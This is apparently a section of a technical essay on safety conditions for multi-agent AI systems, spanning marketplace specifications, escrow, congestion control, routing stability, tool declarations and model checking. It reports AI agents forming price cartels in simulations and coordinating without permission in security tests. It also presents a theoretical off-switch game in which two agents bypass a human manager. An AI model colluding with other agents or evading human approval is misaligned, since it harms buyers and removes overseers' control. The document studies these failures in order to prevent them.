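Ratings can also become inaccurate without fraud, if agents copy one another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared AI agents with people in Music Lab, a 2006 experiment on how popularity affects which songs people download. Seeing earlier recommendations shifted the agents' own away from their independent judgement. By a standard statistical measure, the shift was about nine times as large as in people when the influence was weak and four times as large when it was strong. The comparison is rough because the materials and tasks differed. Still, a high rating from many agents may contain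 little more information than the first few ratings.

Random audits are harder to manipulate than complaints or ratings because they include orders that nobody complained about. An operator can compare a seller's displayed rating with its success rate in the audits and limit the gap between them. This limit applies to an error in the information that trust depends on, rather than to trust itself.

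### Averages and separate floors

Outcome floors limit results directly, and their time window matters because a harmful result may be brief or lasting. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) found that AI agents in a simulated freight market agreed strongly from the first day, but whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions. If a concentration limit covers only one day, an initial rush and lasting dominance look the same.

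An operator could instead combine several results into one number. Karten and colleagues do this in Agent Bazaar with their Economic Alignment Score:

EAS = ¼[(1 − b)(1 − σ) + d(1 − Φ) + m + p].

The four parts measure stability, integrity, welfare and profit, and each runs from 0 to 1. The variable b is the bankruptcy rate, σ is price volatility, d is the rate at which buyers detect Sybil sellers, Φ is the rate of deceptive purchases, m is the market's survival rate and p is the agents' profit.

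A market with perfect stability, welfare and profit but an integrity score of 0 gets an average of 0.75. Raising the pass mark helps only if it becomes very strict. If the average is A, the other three scores add up to at most 3, so the integrity score must be at least 4A − 3. Guaranteeing an integrity score of 0.9 therefore requires a pass mark of 0.975. This would reject a market that scores 0.95 on everything, even though that market would pass a separate minimum of 0.9 for each score.

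Multiplying the parts would give the market without integrity a score of 0, but strength in one part could still make up for moderate weakness in another. Setting a separate minimum for each part prevents this. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) takes a similar approach to training, in which agents should improve their performance within mandatory limits and no other gain can make up for a violation.

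An average is more useful than floors for ranking models, which is how Karten and colleagues use their Economic Alignment Score, because floors can't rank two markets that both pass. But the score would make a poor safety threshold even with a high pass mark, because it scales each part to the best-scoring model. If profit is scaled in simple proportion, a model that earns 80 when the best earns 100 gets 0.8 for profit. If a new model then earns 160, the first model's profit score drops to 0.5 although its behaviour hasn't changed.

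### A cartel with honest records

A price cartel is a hard case for any set of conditions. Frontier models have formed de facto cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition that Karten and colleagues cite. Suppose five sellers agree to charge 3 for an item that costs 1 to stock, when each could break even at about 1.33. They don't overload any shared resource, so the capacity condition holds. Their prices never change, so they satisfy any limit on pace. They also satisfy the dispersion condition, provided that leaving a price alone doesn't count as a move. Every listing and sale is recorded accurately. Buyers still pay more than twice the break-even price.

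The cartel also passes some outcome floors. The deception rate is zero. Concentration, the sum of squared market shares, is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, the lowest possible value for five sellers. The cartel could even get a perfect Economic Alignment Score, because nobody goes bankrupt, prices are steady and profits are high. The score measures welfare by the market's survival rate, which leaves out what buyers pay.

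A limit on prices relative to costs would detect the cartel, but it needs cost data that sellers may hide or exaggerate. It can also raise false alarms. Firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Agent Bazaar charged 1.9 times the cost of an item, and Karten and colleagues do not report that the firms had agreed on a price. High prices are a reason to investigate but do not prove collusion.

### A specification for an agent marketplace

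Imagine a marketplace where agents from many companies buy and sell data-processing jobs. The jobs run on a shared pool with 1,000 units of computing capacity, and the platform holds each payment until delivery. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call this kind of arrangement federated governance. Several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and none of them controls the whole system. The conditions should therefore depend on what the platform can observe, and not on the agents' private reasoning or feedback gains. A full specification might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

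| Condition | Threshold | Time window | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Use plus reservations at most 900 units | Every moment | Queue the new claim |
| Pace | At least 10 minutes between price changes on a listing, and at most 10% per change | Each change | Refuse the change |
| Dispersion | At most 20% of active agents cancel orders, withdraw money or switch to the same seller | Any one minute | Delay further requests by a random 1 to 10 minutes |
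| Progress | At least 99% of valid requests get a decision within 15 minutes | Each day | Alert engineers, who add capacity or shorten delays |
| Records | Every change matches a certified transaction and a log entry | Every change, plus a nightly recount | Refuse the change, or freeze accounts that don't add up |
| Separate duties | Buyer, seller and delivery checker have different verified owners | Each order | Hold the payment |
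| Identity | Every account has a verified owner and inherits that owner's record | Before the first trade | Refuse the account |
| Deception | At most 2% of orders involve a false listing | Weekly audit of 400 random orders | If 14 or more are false, double sellers' deposits and the number of audits |
| Rating accuracy | Ratings within 5 percentage points of audited success, for each band of ratings | Each month | Display audited success rates instead |
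| Buyers' welfare | Median price at most 1.5 times estimated cost | 30 days | Investigate possible collusion |
| Concentration | Sum of squared market shares at most 0.25 | 90 days | Review barriers to new sellers |

The capacity limit includes a safety margin, so the pool can lose a 100-unit rack of machines without becoming overloaded. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) uses the same principle in a design for an office building whose occupied rooms must not exceed 28°C. Since the temperature forecast may be off by 1.2 degrees, a checker rejects any plan with a predicted peak above 26.8°C.

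Ghoroghi also distinguishes limits a system makes impossible to break from limits it can only audit afterwards. The marketplace can refuse an early price change because it controls the listing. Germany's noon rule depends on stations obeying it, and Radio Hamburg's *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel* reports that the federal cartel office has recorded many deviations. False listings and high prices also have to be audited, because nobody can reliably recognise them in advance.

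The deception limit allows at most 2% of orders to involve a false listing. An audit can test this by checking a random sample of 400 orders and reporting a breach if 14 or more involve one. If the true rate is exactly 2%, the audit will raise a false alarm about 3% of the time. If the true rate is 5%, it will detect the breach about 94% of the time.

The thresholds also have to be compatible. If every active agent tries to withdraw money at once, a fifth can do so immediately and the rest follow over the next ten minutes at about 9% a minute, which stays within the dispersion limit. The progress deadline is fifteen minutes because these delays would take up almost all of a ten-minute deadline.

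An operator should test the responses as well as the thresholds, because agents may not react in proportion to a change in incentives. In the simulated economies of *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), raising one incentive by 8% had no measurable effect, while lowering a competing incentive by the same absolute amount changed the population's behaviour completely. This result comes from a single environment, but it suggests that a slightly larger deposit may not produce slightly more honesty.

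## How can a system-wide condition become a rule each agent can follow?

The marketplace's conditions describe the whole platform, but each agent acts on its own and sees only part of it. An operator can turn a shared limit into a rule for each agent by dividing it into separate limits. In the earlier example of a pool of 100 units, with 60 in use and 40 free, the operator could give each of two agents an allowance of 20. If neither exceeds its allowance, together they add at most 40, so use can't pass 100, whatever order they act in. The agents don't need to exchange messages or read the meter, so an out-of-date reading can no longer cause an overload.

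The allowances are wasteful, though. Agent A can't run a job that needs 30 units, even when agent B needs nothing and all 40 units are idle. The problem gets worse with more agents. If ten agents have 4 units each, A would need seven other agents' allowances as well as its own to run that job.

Any limit on a sum can be divided among the agents. In the pool whose meter was a minute late, for example, the agents' combined feedback gain had to stay below 1. Two agents can satisfy this condition by each keeping its gain below 0.5, which requires knowing how many agents there are but not the other agent's gain.

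### Setting capacity aside and lending it

*The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) describes a more flexible arrangement for databases, in which a program can reserve part of a quantity for later use, much as a bank holds money in escrow. If A reserves 30 of the 40 free units, it may still cancel, so the free amount could end up anywhere between 10 and 40. The database grants another request only if it would fit in the worst case, so B can reserve 10 units but not 30. This guarantees that the database can complete every request it has granted, at any later time and in any order, whichever of the others go ahead. The reservations that repaired the first pool were a simple form of escrow.

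O'Neil designed escrow for long tasks, including those that wait for a person's decision. Under ordinary locking, such a task blocks everyone else who wants to change the same record, whereas escrow blocks only the amount the task might use. However, the database has to be an "expert", in O'Neil's word, on the kind of change a program makes. This is easy for additions and subtractions, because their order doesn't affect the total.

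Escrow sends every request through one database. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina (1994), in *The Demarcation Protocol*, instead let separate sites hold the allowances and lend them to one another. In their example, two air bases have 80 planes each and must keep at least 100 between them. If each base keeps at least 50, it can send away 30 planes without asking the other. For the pool, a loan of 10 units would work like this:

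1. A asks B for 10 units.
2. If B agrees and isn't using them, it lowers its own allowance from 20 to 10.
3. B tells A that it has done so.
4. A raises its allowance from 20 to 30.

B lowers its allowance before A raises its own so that total use can't exceed 100. Until A acts on B's message, the allowances add up to only 30, which leaves 10 units idle. If the message never arrives, those units stay idle but the limit still holds. If A raised its allowance first, the allowances would add up to 50, and total use could exceed 100.

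Agents need to send messages only when a request exceeds their allowance. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina compared their protocol with two-phase commit, a standard method in which both sites lock their records and agree on every change. They calculated that their protocol would handle 83% more transactions per second when transactions were small and messages used few resources, and 25% more when both used many. These figures assume that neither site needs to borrow allowance from the other. When the pool is nearly full, neither has any to lend, and repeated requests only waste the other site's time. They suggest that a site wait after several failed requests. Anthropic's agents, which asked for job slots 30 times a second, would have needed such a rule.

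Loans also need some slack. Two sites can each make some price changes alone if their prices may differ by a small amount, but not if the prices must always be exactly the same.

### Which actions need no coordination?

*Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) identifies exactly when agents can maintain a shared invariant without consulting one another. In its model, each agent checks the invariant against its own copy of the records and makes its change there, and the system merges the copies later.

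Suppose two copies of a system's data start from the same state, and permitted actions change each copy without breaking the invariant along the way. The set of permitted actions is "invariant confluent" with respect to that invariant if merging two such copies always produces a state that satisfies it. Bailis and colleagues proved that a system can keep an invariant true without coordination if and only if its permitted actions have this property. The theorem applies to systems that must also answer every request and eventually bring all copies into agreement.

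To see why the property is necessary, suppose a broken connection separates two agents whose copies are each valid but would merge into an invalid one. Each agent's action is harmless in its own copy, and neither agent can tell whether the other has acted. At least one agent must therefore wait or refuse an action that might have been safe. Otherwise the system must either leave the copies unmerged or break the invariant.

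Whether agents need to coordinate depends on the action. Suppose a bank account holds 50 and its balance may never fall below 0. If one copy of the account records a deposit of 20 and another a deposit of 30, merging them applies both changes and gives 100. No combination of deposits can make the balance negative, so deposits need no coordination. But if two agents each withdraw 40 from separate copies, each copy shows a valid balance of 10 and the merged balance is −30. If a pool instead has an upper limit, agents can release capacity freely but have to coordinate when they claim it.

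Agents have to coordinate to keep names unique only if they insist on particular names. Suppose one copy of the records gives the number 5 to a new employee called Stan, and another gives it to Mary. Each copy is valid on its own, but merging them creates a duplicate. If any unused number will do, the platform can prevent this by giving one agent the even numbers and the other the odd ones. Similarly, the 18 Anthropic agents that chose the branch name "mvp-game-loop" could have avoided a clash by adding their own identifiers to it.

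Allowances work for the same reason. They limit what each agent may do without changing the invariant. If each of two agents may withdraw at most 25 from the account, any merge of their withdrawals is valid.

Avoiding coordination can save a lot of time. Bailis and colleagues estimated that data centres in Virginia and Oregon could agree on only about 12 conflicting changes per second, because each agreement takes 83 milliseconds. They also found that ten of the twelve invariants in a standard benchmark for order-processing databases needed no coordination. A database they designed around this result handled 25 times as many new orders as earlier systems.

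The method protects only the conditions somebody has written down. If an operator forgets one, actions that break it may pass the analysis. Bailis and colleagues recommend more cautious methods for anyone who can't be sure the list is complete.

### Sharing a link of unknown capacity

An operator who hands out allowances has to know the total capacity and the number of users. Computers that send data over the internet usually know neither, and both keep changing.

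In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) traced such "congestion collapses" partly to the sending software. When the network slowed, computers treated delayed packets of data as lost and sent them again, as in a retry storm.

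Jacobson's remedy starts from a principle called "conservation of packets". Once a connection is running steadily, the sender puts a new packet into the network only when an old one has left it. The receiver acknowledges each packet, and the sender uses each acknowledgement as the signal to send another. Acknowledgements can't return faster than the slowest link delivers packets, so the sender automatically matches that link's speed.

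The number of packets in transit on each connection then stays at a fixed value, W. To set W without knowing the link's capacity, the sender follows two rules:

- When a packet is lost, it halves W.
- For each acknowledgement, it adds 1/W to W, which comes to about one extra packet per round trip.

Loss is a useful signal because a missing packet usually means that a queue was full, as packets are rarely damaged in transit on most routes. The sender also needs a good timer so that it doesn't treat late packets as lost. Older timers coped only with loads of up to 30% of capacity. Jacobson's timer adjusts to how much delays vary, and the sender waits longer after each failed attempt.

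Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, showed why adding on the way up and multiplying on the way down leads to equal shares. Suppose two users share a link with a capacity of 100. Each adds 5 per round while there is room, and both halve their use when the total exceeds 100:

| | User 1 | User 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 20 | 50 |
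| First overload | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| After halving | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Second overload | 65 | 40 | 25 |
| After halving | 32.5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Third overload | 57.5 | 45 | 12.5 |
| After halving | 28.75 | 22.5 | 6.25 |

Adding the same amount to both users' shares leaves the difference between them unchanged, and halving both shares halves the difference. After m overloads the difference is 50/2ᵐ, which approaches zero as m grows. If users subtracted a fixed amount after each overload instead of halving, the difference would stay at 50. If they multiplied their shares by a common factor for increases as well as decreases, user 1 would always have 3.5 times as much as user 2.

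Reducing sending rates by a constant factor also helps to prevent collapse. In a congested network, leftover traffic can make queues grow by a constant factor in each interval. Jacobson argued that senders must therefore cut back by a factor too, or the queues will grow faster than the senders slow down.

Jacobson tested the method on four transfers that shared one link. Without it, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were repeats, and about a quarter of the link's capacity went to waste. With it, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the transfers used the full capacity.

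The method still allows overload, because senders find the limit by exceeding it. Use therefore keeps rising and falling around the capacity. This is acceptable for packets, which can be resent, but it would be a poor way to check an account balance. Some later methods react sooner. According to Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*, TCP Vegas began using increasing delay as a warning signal in 1994.

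Equal shares are less certain than the example suggests. Chiu and Jain assumed that all users receive the same signal and respond at the same time. In Jacobson's test, two transfers got 8 kilobytes per second and two got 4.5, which he attributed to differences in the receivers' software. Jacobson also pointed out that the computers at either end can keep total traffic within capacity but can't ensure fair sharing. Only the equipment where traffic meets has enough information to do that, and it could also discard packets from a sender that ignores the rules.

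### Three companies that can't agree on a route

The internet consists of thousands of separately owned networks. They exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which lets each company choose routes by its own criteria and keep those criteria private. Gao and Rexford (2001) showed in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* how such choices can conflict.

Suppose companies X, Y and Z each have a direct link to a customer, D. X would rather reach D through Y, Y through Z, and Z through X. Each accepts only its direct link or this one detour, and the detour works only while the neighbour is using its own direct link. If the companies react one after another, this happens:

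| Step | Change | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone starts on a direct link | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| 1 | X switches to its detour | Via Y | Direct | Direct |
| 2 | Y switches, so X loses its detour | Direct | Via Z | Direct |
| 3 | Z switches, so Y loses its detour | Direct | Direct | Via X |
| 4 | X switches, so Z loses its detour | Via Y | Direct | Direct |

Step 4 leads back to the routes of step 1, so the cycle repeats forever. Reacting in a different order wouldn't help, because no stable arrangement exists. In a stable arrangement, each company would use its detour exactly when its chosen neighbour went direct. Detours and direct links would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three companies.

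Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, call a ring of conflicting preferences like this a "dispute wheel". They proved that a network with no dispute wheel has exactly one stable set of routes, and that a simplified version of BGP always reaches it. They also showed that a single broken link can turn a network with a stable set of routes into one with none.

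A central registry could in principle check every company's preferences in advance, but Gao and Rexford considered this impractical. Companies may not want to reveal their preferences or keep them up to date. The checking problem is also NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every large case. Even if the preferences passed the check, the result might not hold after a link failed.

They instead proposed restricting what each company may choose. Their conditions depend on who pays whom. A customer pays a provider for access to the rest of the internet, while "peers" carry traffic between their customers free of charge. The conditions are:

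1. **Preferences:** A company prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or provider.
2. **Exports:** A company tells its peers and providers only about its own addresses and its customers' routes. It may tell its customers about all its routes.
3. **No cycles:** No company is its own provider, either directly or through a chain of other providers.

Gao and Rexford proved that routes then settle from any starting point, in whatever order companies react, and still settle if networks or links disappear. The proof starts at the destination and works upwards from customers to the providers they pay. Companies that can reach the destination through a customer choose among those routes. Their choices depend only on companies below them, which have already settled, and the ban on cycles ensures that no company is below itself. The remaining companies then settle from the top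 down, choosing routes through their providers or peers.

In the example, suppose X sells access to Y and Z, Y sells access to Z, and all three sell access to D. Only Z breaks a condition, because it prefers to reach its customer D through its provider X rather than by its direct link. If Z uses its direct link instead, Y settles on its detour through Z, X stays on its direct link, and the cycle stops.

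The preference rule also makes business sense, because a company doesn't have to pay a customer to carry traffic. Gao and Rexford suggest that companies were already following such rules, which might explain why nobody had seen the internet's routes oscillate in this way. The ban on cycles is harder to follow alone, since no company knows the whole chain of providers. But a registry can check it quickly using only a list of each company's providers.

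*Neighbor-Specific BGP* notes that the conditions for stability may be too restrictive for providers that want to offer different routes to different neighbours. The stable routes also may not be the best for the internet as a whole, even though each company has the best route available given its neighbours' choices, as drivers do in Pigou's example.

### When nobody knows what an action will do

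Both sets of internet rules rely on easily obtained information. A sender can detect a missing packet, and a company knows which of its neighbours are customers. A platform can give AI agents similar information, such as a meter reading or a notice that it has throttled them.

The internet rules also place little burden on those who follow them. Jacobson's congestion rule takes three lines of code, and the preference rule tends to save companies money. AI agents may lose more by following a rule, as on the throttled server, where any agent that held back got less computing power. An agent may gain even more from breaking a rule when others obey it.

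The biggest difference is that AI agents' actions often have unknown effects. Sending a packet adds one packet to the network, and a withdrawal of 40 lowers a balance by 40. But an agent with command-line access can do almost anything, possibly without anyone knowing in advance what it will read or change. Without that information, an operator can't tell which actions need coordination.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of this kind on a live cluster of servers. A faulty update had left three services running the wrong software version. Agent A had to repair them, while agent B had to create a trial copy of one of them. A listed the affected services before the copy existed, and B read the version before A had repaired it, so B built the copy with the wrong version. Both agents reported success, but the cluster now contained a faulty copy that might later have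 received real traffic. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended up with the right version.

B relied on something it had read, and A changed it afterwards. Giving each agent its own set of objects to change wouldn't have helped, because the agents never changed the same object.

Databases have standard ways to prevent this, but they suit agents poorly. An agent may hold a lock for minutes while it reasons, and restarting it after a conflict throws away its work. In ten test workloads, locking was only 1.04 times as fast as running one agent at a time. Restarting was slower than running them one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. When the agents ran without coordination, only 13% of trials succeeded.

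CoAgent warns an agent when another has changed something it read, and the agent decides whether its plan still works and repairs the parts that don't. Before each change, the system records how to undo it, so it can reverse changes that happened in the wrong order. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn, and its accuracy was within 5% of that approach. But its guarantee depends on agents judging the warnings correctly, and an inexpensive model misjudged their relevance in 5% of trials.

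CoAgent needs to know what each tool reads and writes. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, show what such a declaration might contain:

- **Effect:** whether the tool only calculates, reads data, makes a change that someone can correct later, or makes one that nobody can take back, such as a payment.
- **Repetition:** whether using the tool twice has the same result as using it once. Moving a meeting does, but sending an email doesn't.
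- **Footprint:** which records the tool reads and writes. For example, a tool may read all calendar events or change only the one with a given number.

With these declarations, a platform can let two actions run at the same time if neither changes anything the other reads or writes. This check would have detected both conflicts on the cluster, because A's list covered all services and B added one, and B read a version number that A then changed.

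Each tool can also declare whether it is safe to repeat, to help stop agents from making the same change twice. Repeating a payment takes the money twice, although repeating a packet does little harm. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a study in which leading agents repeated a change in 56% to 74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. Giving each request a unique key, so that the service can recognise a repeat, reduced the rate from 28% to 4%.

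The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, already lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. But the standard treats these labels as advice, and a survey of 98,291 tools found them too coarse to show what a call would do. Training agents to respect declared effects isn't enough either. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models to ask before taking irreversible actions, and the habit carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools. A platform should therefore check the declarations itself.

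Footprints alone don't restore everything escrow needs, because they show that a tool changes the pool's meter but not by how much. A tool for claiming capacity would also have to declare the amount, so that the platform could compare it with the agent's allowance.

The platform also has to act on a declaration at the right time. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) proposes that an agent submit each action in a fixed format, and that the platform carry it out on the same version of the shared state it was checked against. If the state has changed since the check, the platform must check again. *Atomix* (2026) describes adapters between agents and their tools. They record what a task reads and might change, and hold back irreversible effects until the whole task is ready to go through.

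Even accurate declarations may not be enough if the platform considers each action separately. *Cordon* (2026) points out that whether an effect is acceptable can depend on several earlier steps. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and permission to send email, but not to email someone the file's contents. A check on either action alone would let the message through.

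## What can be proved before the agents are running?

Checking each action separately can miss harm that several actions cause together, and approving each agent separately has the same weakness. Suppose one agent on a company's platform can add suppliers to the accounts, and another can pay any supplier listed there. Each agent passes a check that it can't send money to a fake company alone, but together they can add a fake company and pay it.

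*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) reduces the problem to three capabilities. Agent A has capability a, agent B has capability b, and anyone with both can also obtain c, which the platform forbids. Each agent is safe alone because it can't reach c with only its own capability, but a group that contains both agents can.

The mathematics is elementary, as Spera acknowledges, and security engineers have known for decades that harmless permissions can be dangerous in combination. But the example matters in practice because an operator can't rule out c by examining A and B separately, however carefully. The danger comes from the rule that joins them, so the operator has to examine the capabilities of the whole group.

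This is quick once someone has written down the rules. A program pools all the agents' capabilities, adds everything the rules allow, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The group is safe if the final set contains nothing forbidden. The hard part is knowing the rules, since a missing rule can make a dangerous group look safe. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded agent tasks included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Such rules are therefore common, though the figure doesn't show how often they lead to harm. (Spera works at a company, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the method.)

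*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often safe parts of a single agent become unsafe together. The parts are the agent's memory, instructions and tools, which software updates as the agent gains experience. In the paper's illustration, one update adds Bob to the people who may use the company's bank accounts, and another adds a new account. Either update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

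Two updates can each be safe alone but unsafe together. In tests on three benchmarks, this happened in 43 of 1,411 pairs where the agent behaved safely without either update and with each one alone. Checking every pair isn't enough either, because 18 of 716 sets of three updates were unsafe even though every smaller combination was safe. The number of combinations also grows quickly. With 20 versions each of the memory, instructions and tools, there are 1,200 pairs and 8,000 sets of three, and one more version of any part adds 440 combinations. All the tests used the same language model, so the rates may differ for others.

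A group of agents can fail for reasons other than their interaction. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend testing whether interaction is the cause by removing the link between the agents and comparing the results. If the failure is unchanged, the interaction probably didn't cause it. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison by testing each update alone.

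Approving agents separately also assumes that they will act separately. But *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes security tests in 2026 during which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic coordinated without permission.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Agents can also give answers that are reasonable separately but impossible together. Suppose one agent forecasts a 60% chance that the Republican will win an election, and another forecasts a 60% chance for the Democrat. Only one can win, so the probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. If a platform offers to buy bets at these prices, it can lose money whatever happens. Someone who sells it a bet on each candidate, each paying $1 if that candidate wins, collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

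*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) measures such contradictions by the residual, which is the distance from the agents' forecasts to the nearest consistent set. In the election example, the nearest consistent forecasts are 50% and 50%, so the residual is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. Kotawala proved that consistency within each agent guarantees consistency overall only if no logical relation links one agent's questions to another's.

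To see how often contradictions arise, Kotawala took 469 groups of related questions and divided each group among four language models in four random ways, for 1,876 tests. Each model's own answers were consistent. The combined answers had a residual above zero in the following shares of tests:

| Relation between the questions | Tests with a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes will happen | 94% |
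| One statement is the opposite of the other | 66% |
| One statement is "A or B" | 43% |
| One statement is "A and B" | 33% |

The rates are higher partly because the relations are stricter. The probabilities of competing outcomes must add up to exactly 1, so even a tiny mismatch counts as a contradiction, whereas the probability of "A and B" can lie anywhere within a range. The size of the residual is therefore more informative than the rate. When Kotawala repeated the test of competing outcomes with stronger models, contradictions appeared in 98% of cases, but the average residual fell from 0.118 to 0.072.

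How much harm a contradiction does depends on who uses the forecasts. Kotawala simulated bettors who divided their money in proportion to the forecast probabilities. Correcting the forecasts first increased the share of money on the winning outcome by about 18% on average. For bettors whose method already removed contradictions before betting, the gain was less than 1%, and the margin of error included zero. A platform can therefore avoid most of the loss if whoever acts on the answers first checks them against each other. The correction can be as simple as subtracting 10 percentage points from each candidate's chances. But it works only for relations that someone has written down, and consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

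### Agents that would each wait for a person

AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people oversee it and switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that two agents that are each corrigible alone can stop being corrigible when they are together.

In their example, each of two agents controls one advertising campaign. An agent can launch its campaign, scrap it, or wait for a manager to decide. The manager knows what each campaign is worth but sometimes chooses badly. Given a choice between a campaign worth 1 and no campaign, the manager picks the campaign 73% of the time. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, though it is very unsure of both figures. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the company gets 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's.

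If the other campaign is off, an agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. When both campaigns are possible, the agents' expectations are as follows, with agent 1's first in each cell:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Suppose both agents plan to wait. Agent 1 expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting, so it launches. Agent 2 now expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Agent 1 has no reason to go back to waiting, because that would now give it −0.18. Both agents bypass the manager, even though both expected a better result from waiting together. Each launches because the manager might otherwise run only the other agent's campaign.

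The example depends on some delicate conditions. On its own, an agent this uncertain waits only if it expects its campaign to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5, so 0.48 is close to the limit. The manager must also be fallible, because if the manager always chose the best option, neither agent could do better than to wait.

Agrawal and colleagues also proved that the problem disappears when the value of both actions is the sum of their separate values. Each agent's decision then doesn't depend on the other's, so agents that would wait on their own also wait when they run together. But a small departure from this can bring the problem back. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that values its own campaign at 0.40 will no longer wait when the other launches, because its launch is now worth 0.55.

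These are theoretical results about agents that calculate expected values, and the researchers did not test language models. A platform can also avoid relying on the agents' incentives by making it impossible to launch a campaign without the manager's approval.

### Promises that fit together

In these examples, approval of one agent depended on an unstated assumption about another. An agent can safely pay any listed supplier if all the suppliers are genuine. An advertising agent waits for the manager if the other campaign is off. Assume–guarantee reasoning turns such assumptions into contracts, which state what an agent guarantees if the others behave in a certain way. Cliff Jones proposed a method of this kind for concurrent programs in 1983.

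Suppose agent A sends jobs to agent B, whose inbox has room for 10. If the inbox overflows, B restarts and loses track of which jobs it has removed. Their contracts might look like this:

| Agent | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A | B confirms a job only after removing it from the inbox | The inbox never holds more than 10 jobs |
| B | The inbox never holds more than 10 jobs | B confirms a job only after removing it from the inbox |

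A can meet its contract by sending a job only when fewer than 10 earlier jobs are unconfirmed. If B confirms each job only after removing it from the inbox, every job in the inbox is unconfirmed, so the inbox can't hold more than 10. B can meet its contract by keeping a list of the jobs it has removed. The list stays accurate as long as B doesn't restart.

The two guarantees can rely on each other without circularity because both hold at the start, when the inbox is empty, and neither can be the first to fail. If one agent did fail first, the other would have kept its guarantee until then, so the failing agent must have broken its own contract, which the separate checks have ruled out.

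The same argument doesn't work for promises of progress. If each agent guarantees to reply once the other has replied, both can wait forever without breaking their contracts. Circular contracts can establish safety properties, but liveness properties need a further argument, such as one based on a rule about who goes first.

Contracts are useful on a platform where several companies own the agents. A's owner can check A without seeing B's code, and B's owner can switch to a new model as long as B still meets its contract. In the supplier example, the agent that adds suppliers could guarantee that a person has verified each one, and the agent that pays them could rely on this.

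Someone still has to show that each agent meets its contract. This is straightforward for a few lines of ordinary code that count unconfirmed jobs, but telling a language model to count them doesn't guarantee that it will do so correctly. The operator can instead put the counting rule in software between A and the inbox, so that A can't send an eleventh job.

### Searching every order of events

Contracts help only if someone has thought of the right ones. A model checker is a program that searches a simplified description of a system for any sequence of events that breaks a stated condition, so it can find flaws that nobody has anticipated.

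Suppose agents A and B each need to edit two files, X and Y. An agent locks a file before using it and releases both files when it has finished. A locks X first and then Y, while B locks Y first and then X. A model checker examines this arrangement as follows:

1. **States:** Each agent has no locks, its first lock or both locks, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 combinations.
2. **Transitions:** The description states which steps are possible. For example, an agent can lock a file only if the other agent hasn't locked it.
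3. **Search:** The checker starts where neither agent has a lock. It follows every possible step, then every possible step from the resulting states, until it finds no new ones. Here it reaches six of the nine combinations.
4. **Counterexample:** In one of those six states, A has locked X and B has locked Y. Each needs the other's file, so neither can continue. The checker reports this deadlock and the steps that led to it: A locks X, then B locks Y.

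The remedy is for both agents to lock X first. The checker then finds five states, and at least one agent can continue in each.

Engineers often write such descriptions in TLA+, a language that Lamport designed. The description gives the system's variables, their possible starting values and a formula for how they may change in one step. A program called TLC then does the search.

The number of states can grow too large to search. Ten agents with 10 states each have 10 billion combinations, which take almost three hours to check at a million per second. With 11 agents it takes 28 hours, and with 15 it takes about 32 years. Shared variables multiply the total again, so adding a meter with 101 possible readings turns 10 billion combinations into about a trillion.

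In practice, the rules often make many combinations unreachable, as with the two files. Symmetry can also reduce the number to check. If the 10 agents are interchangeable, the checker has to track only how many are in each state, which leaves 92,378 combinations. Agents with different tasks or permissions aren't interchangeable, but contracts may still let an operator check each one against a simple stand-in for the others.

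### Repairing a protocol from its failures

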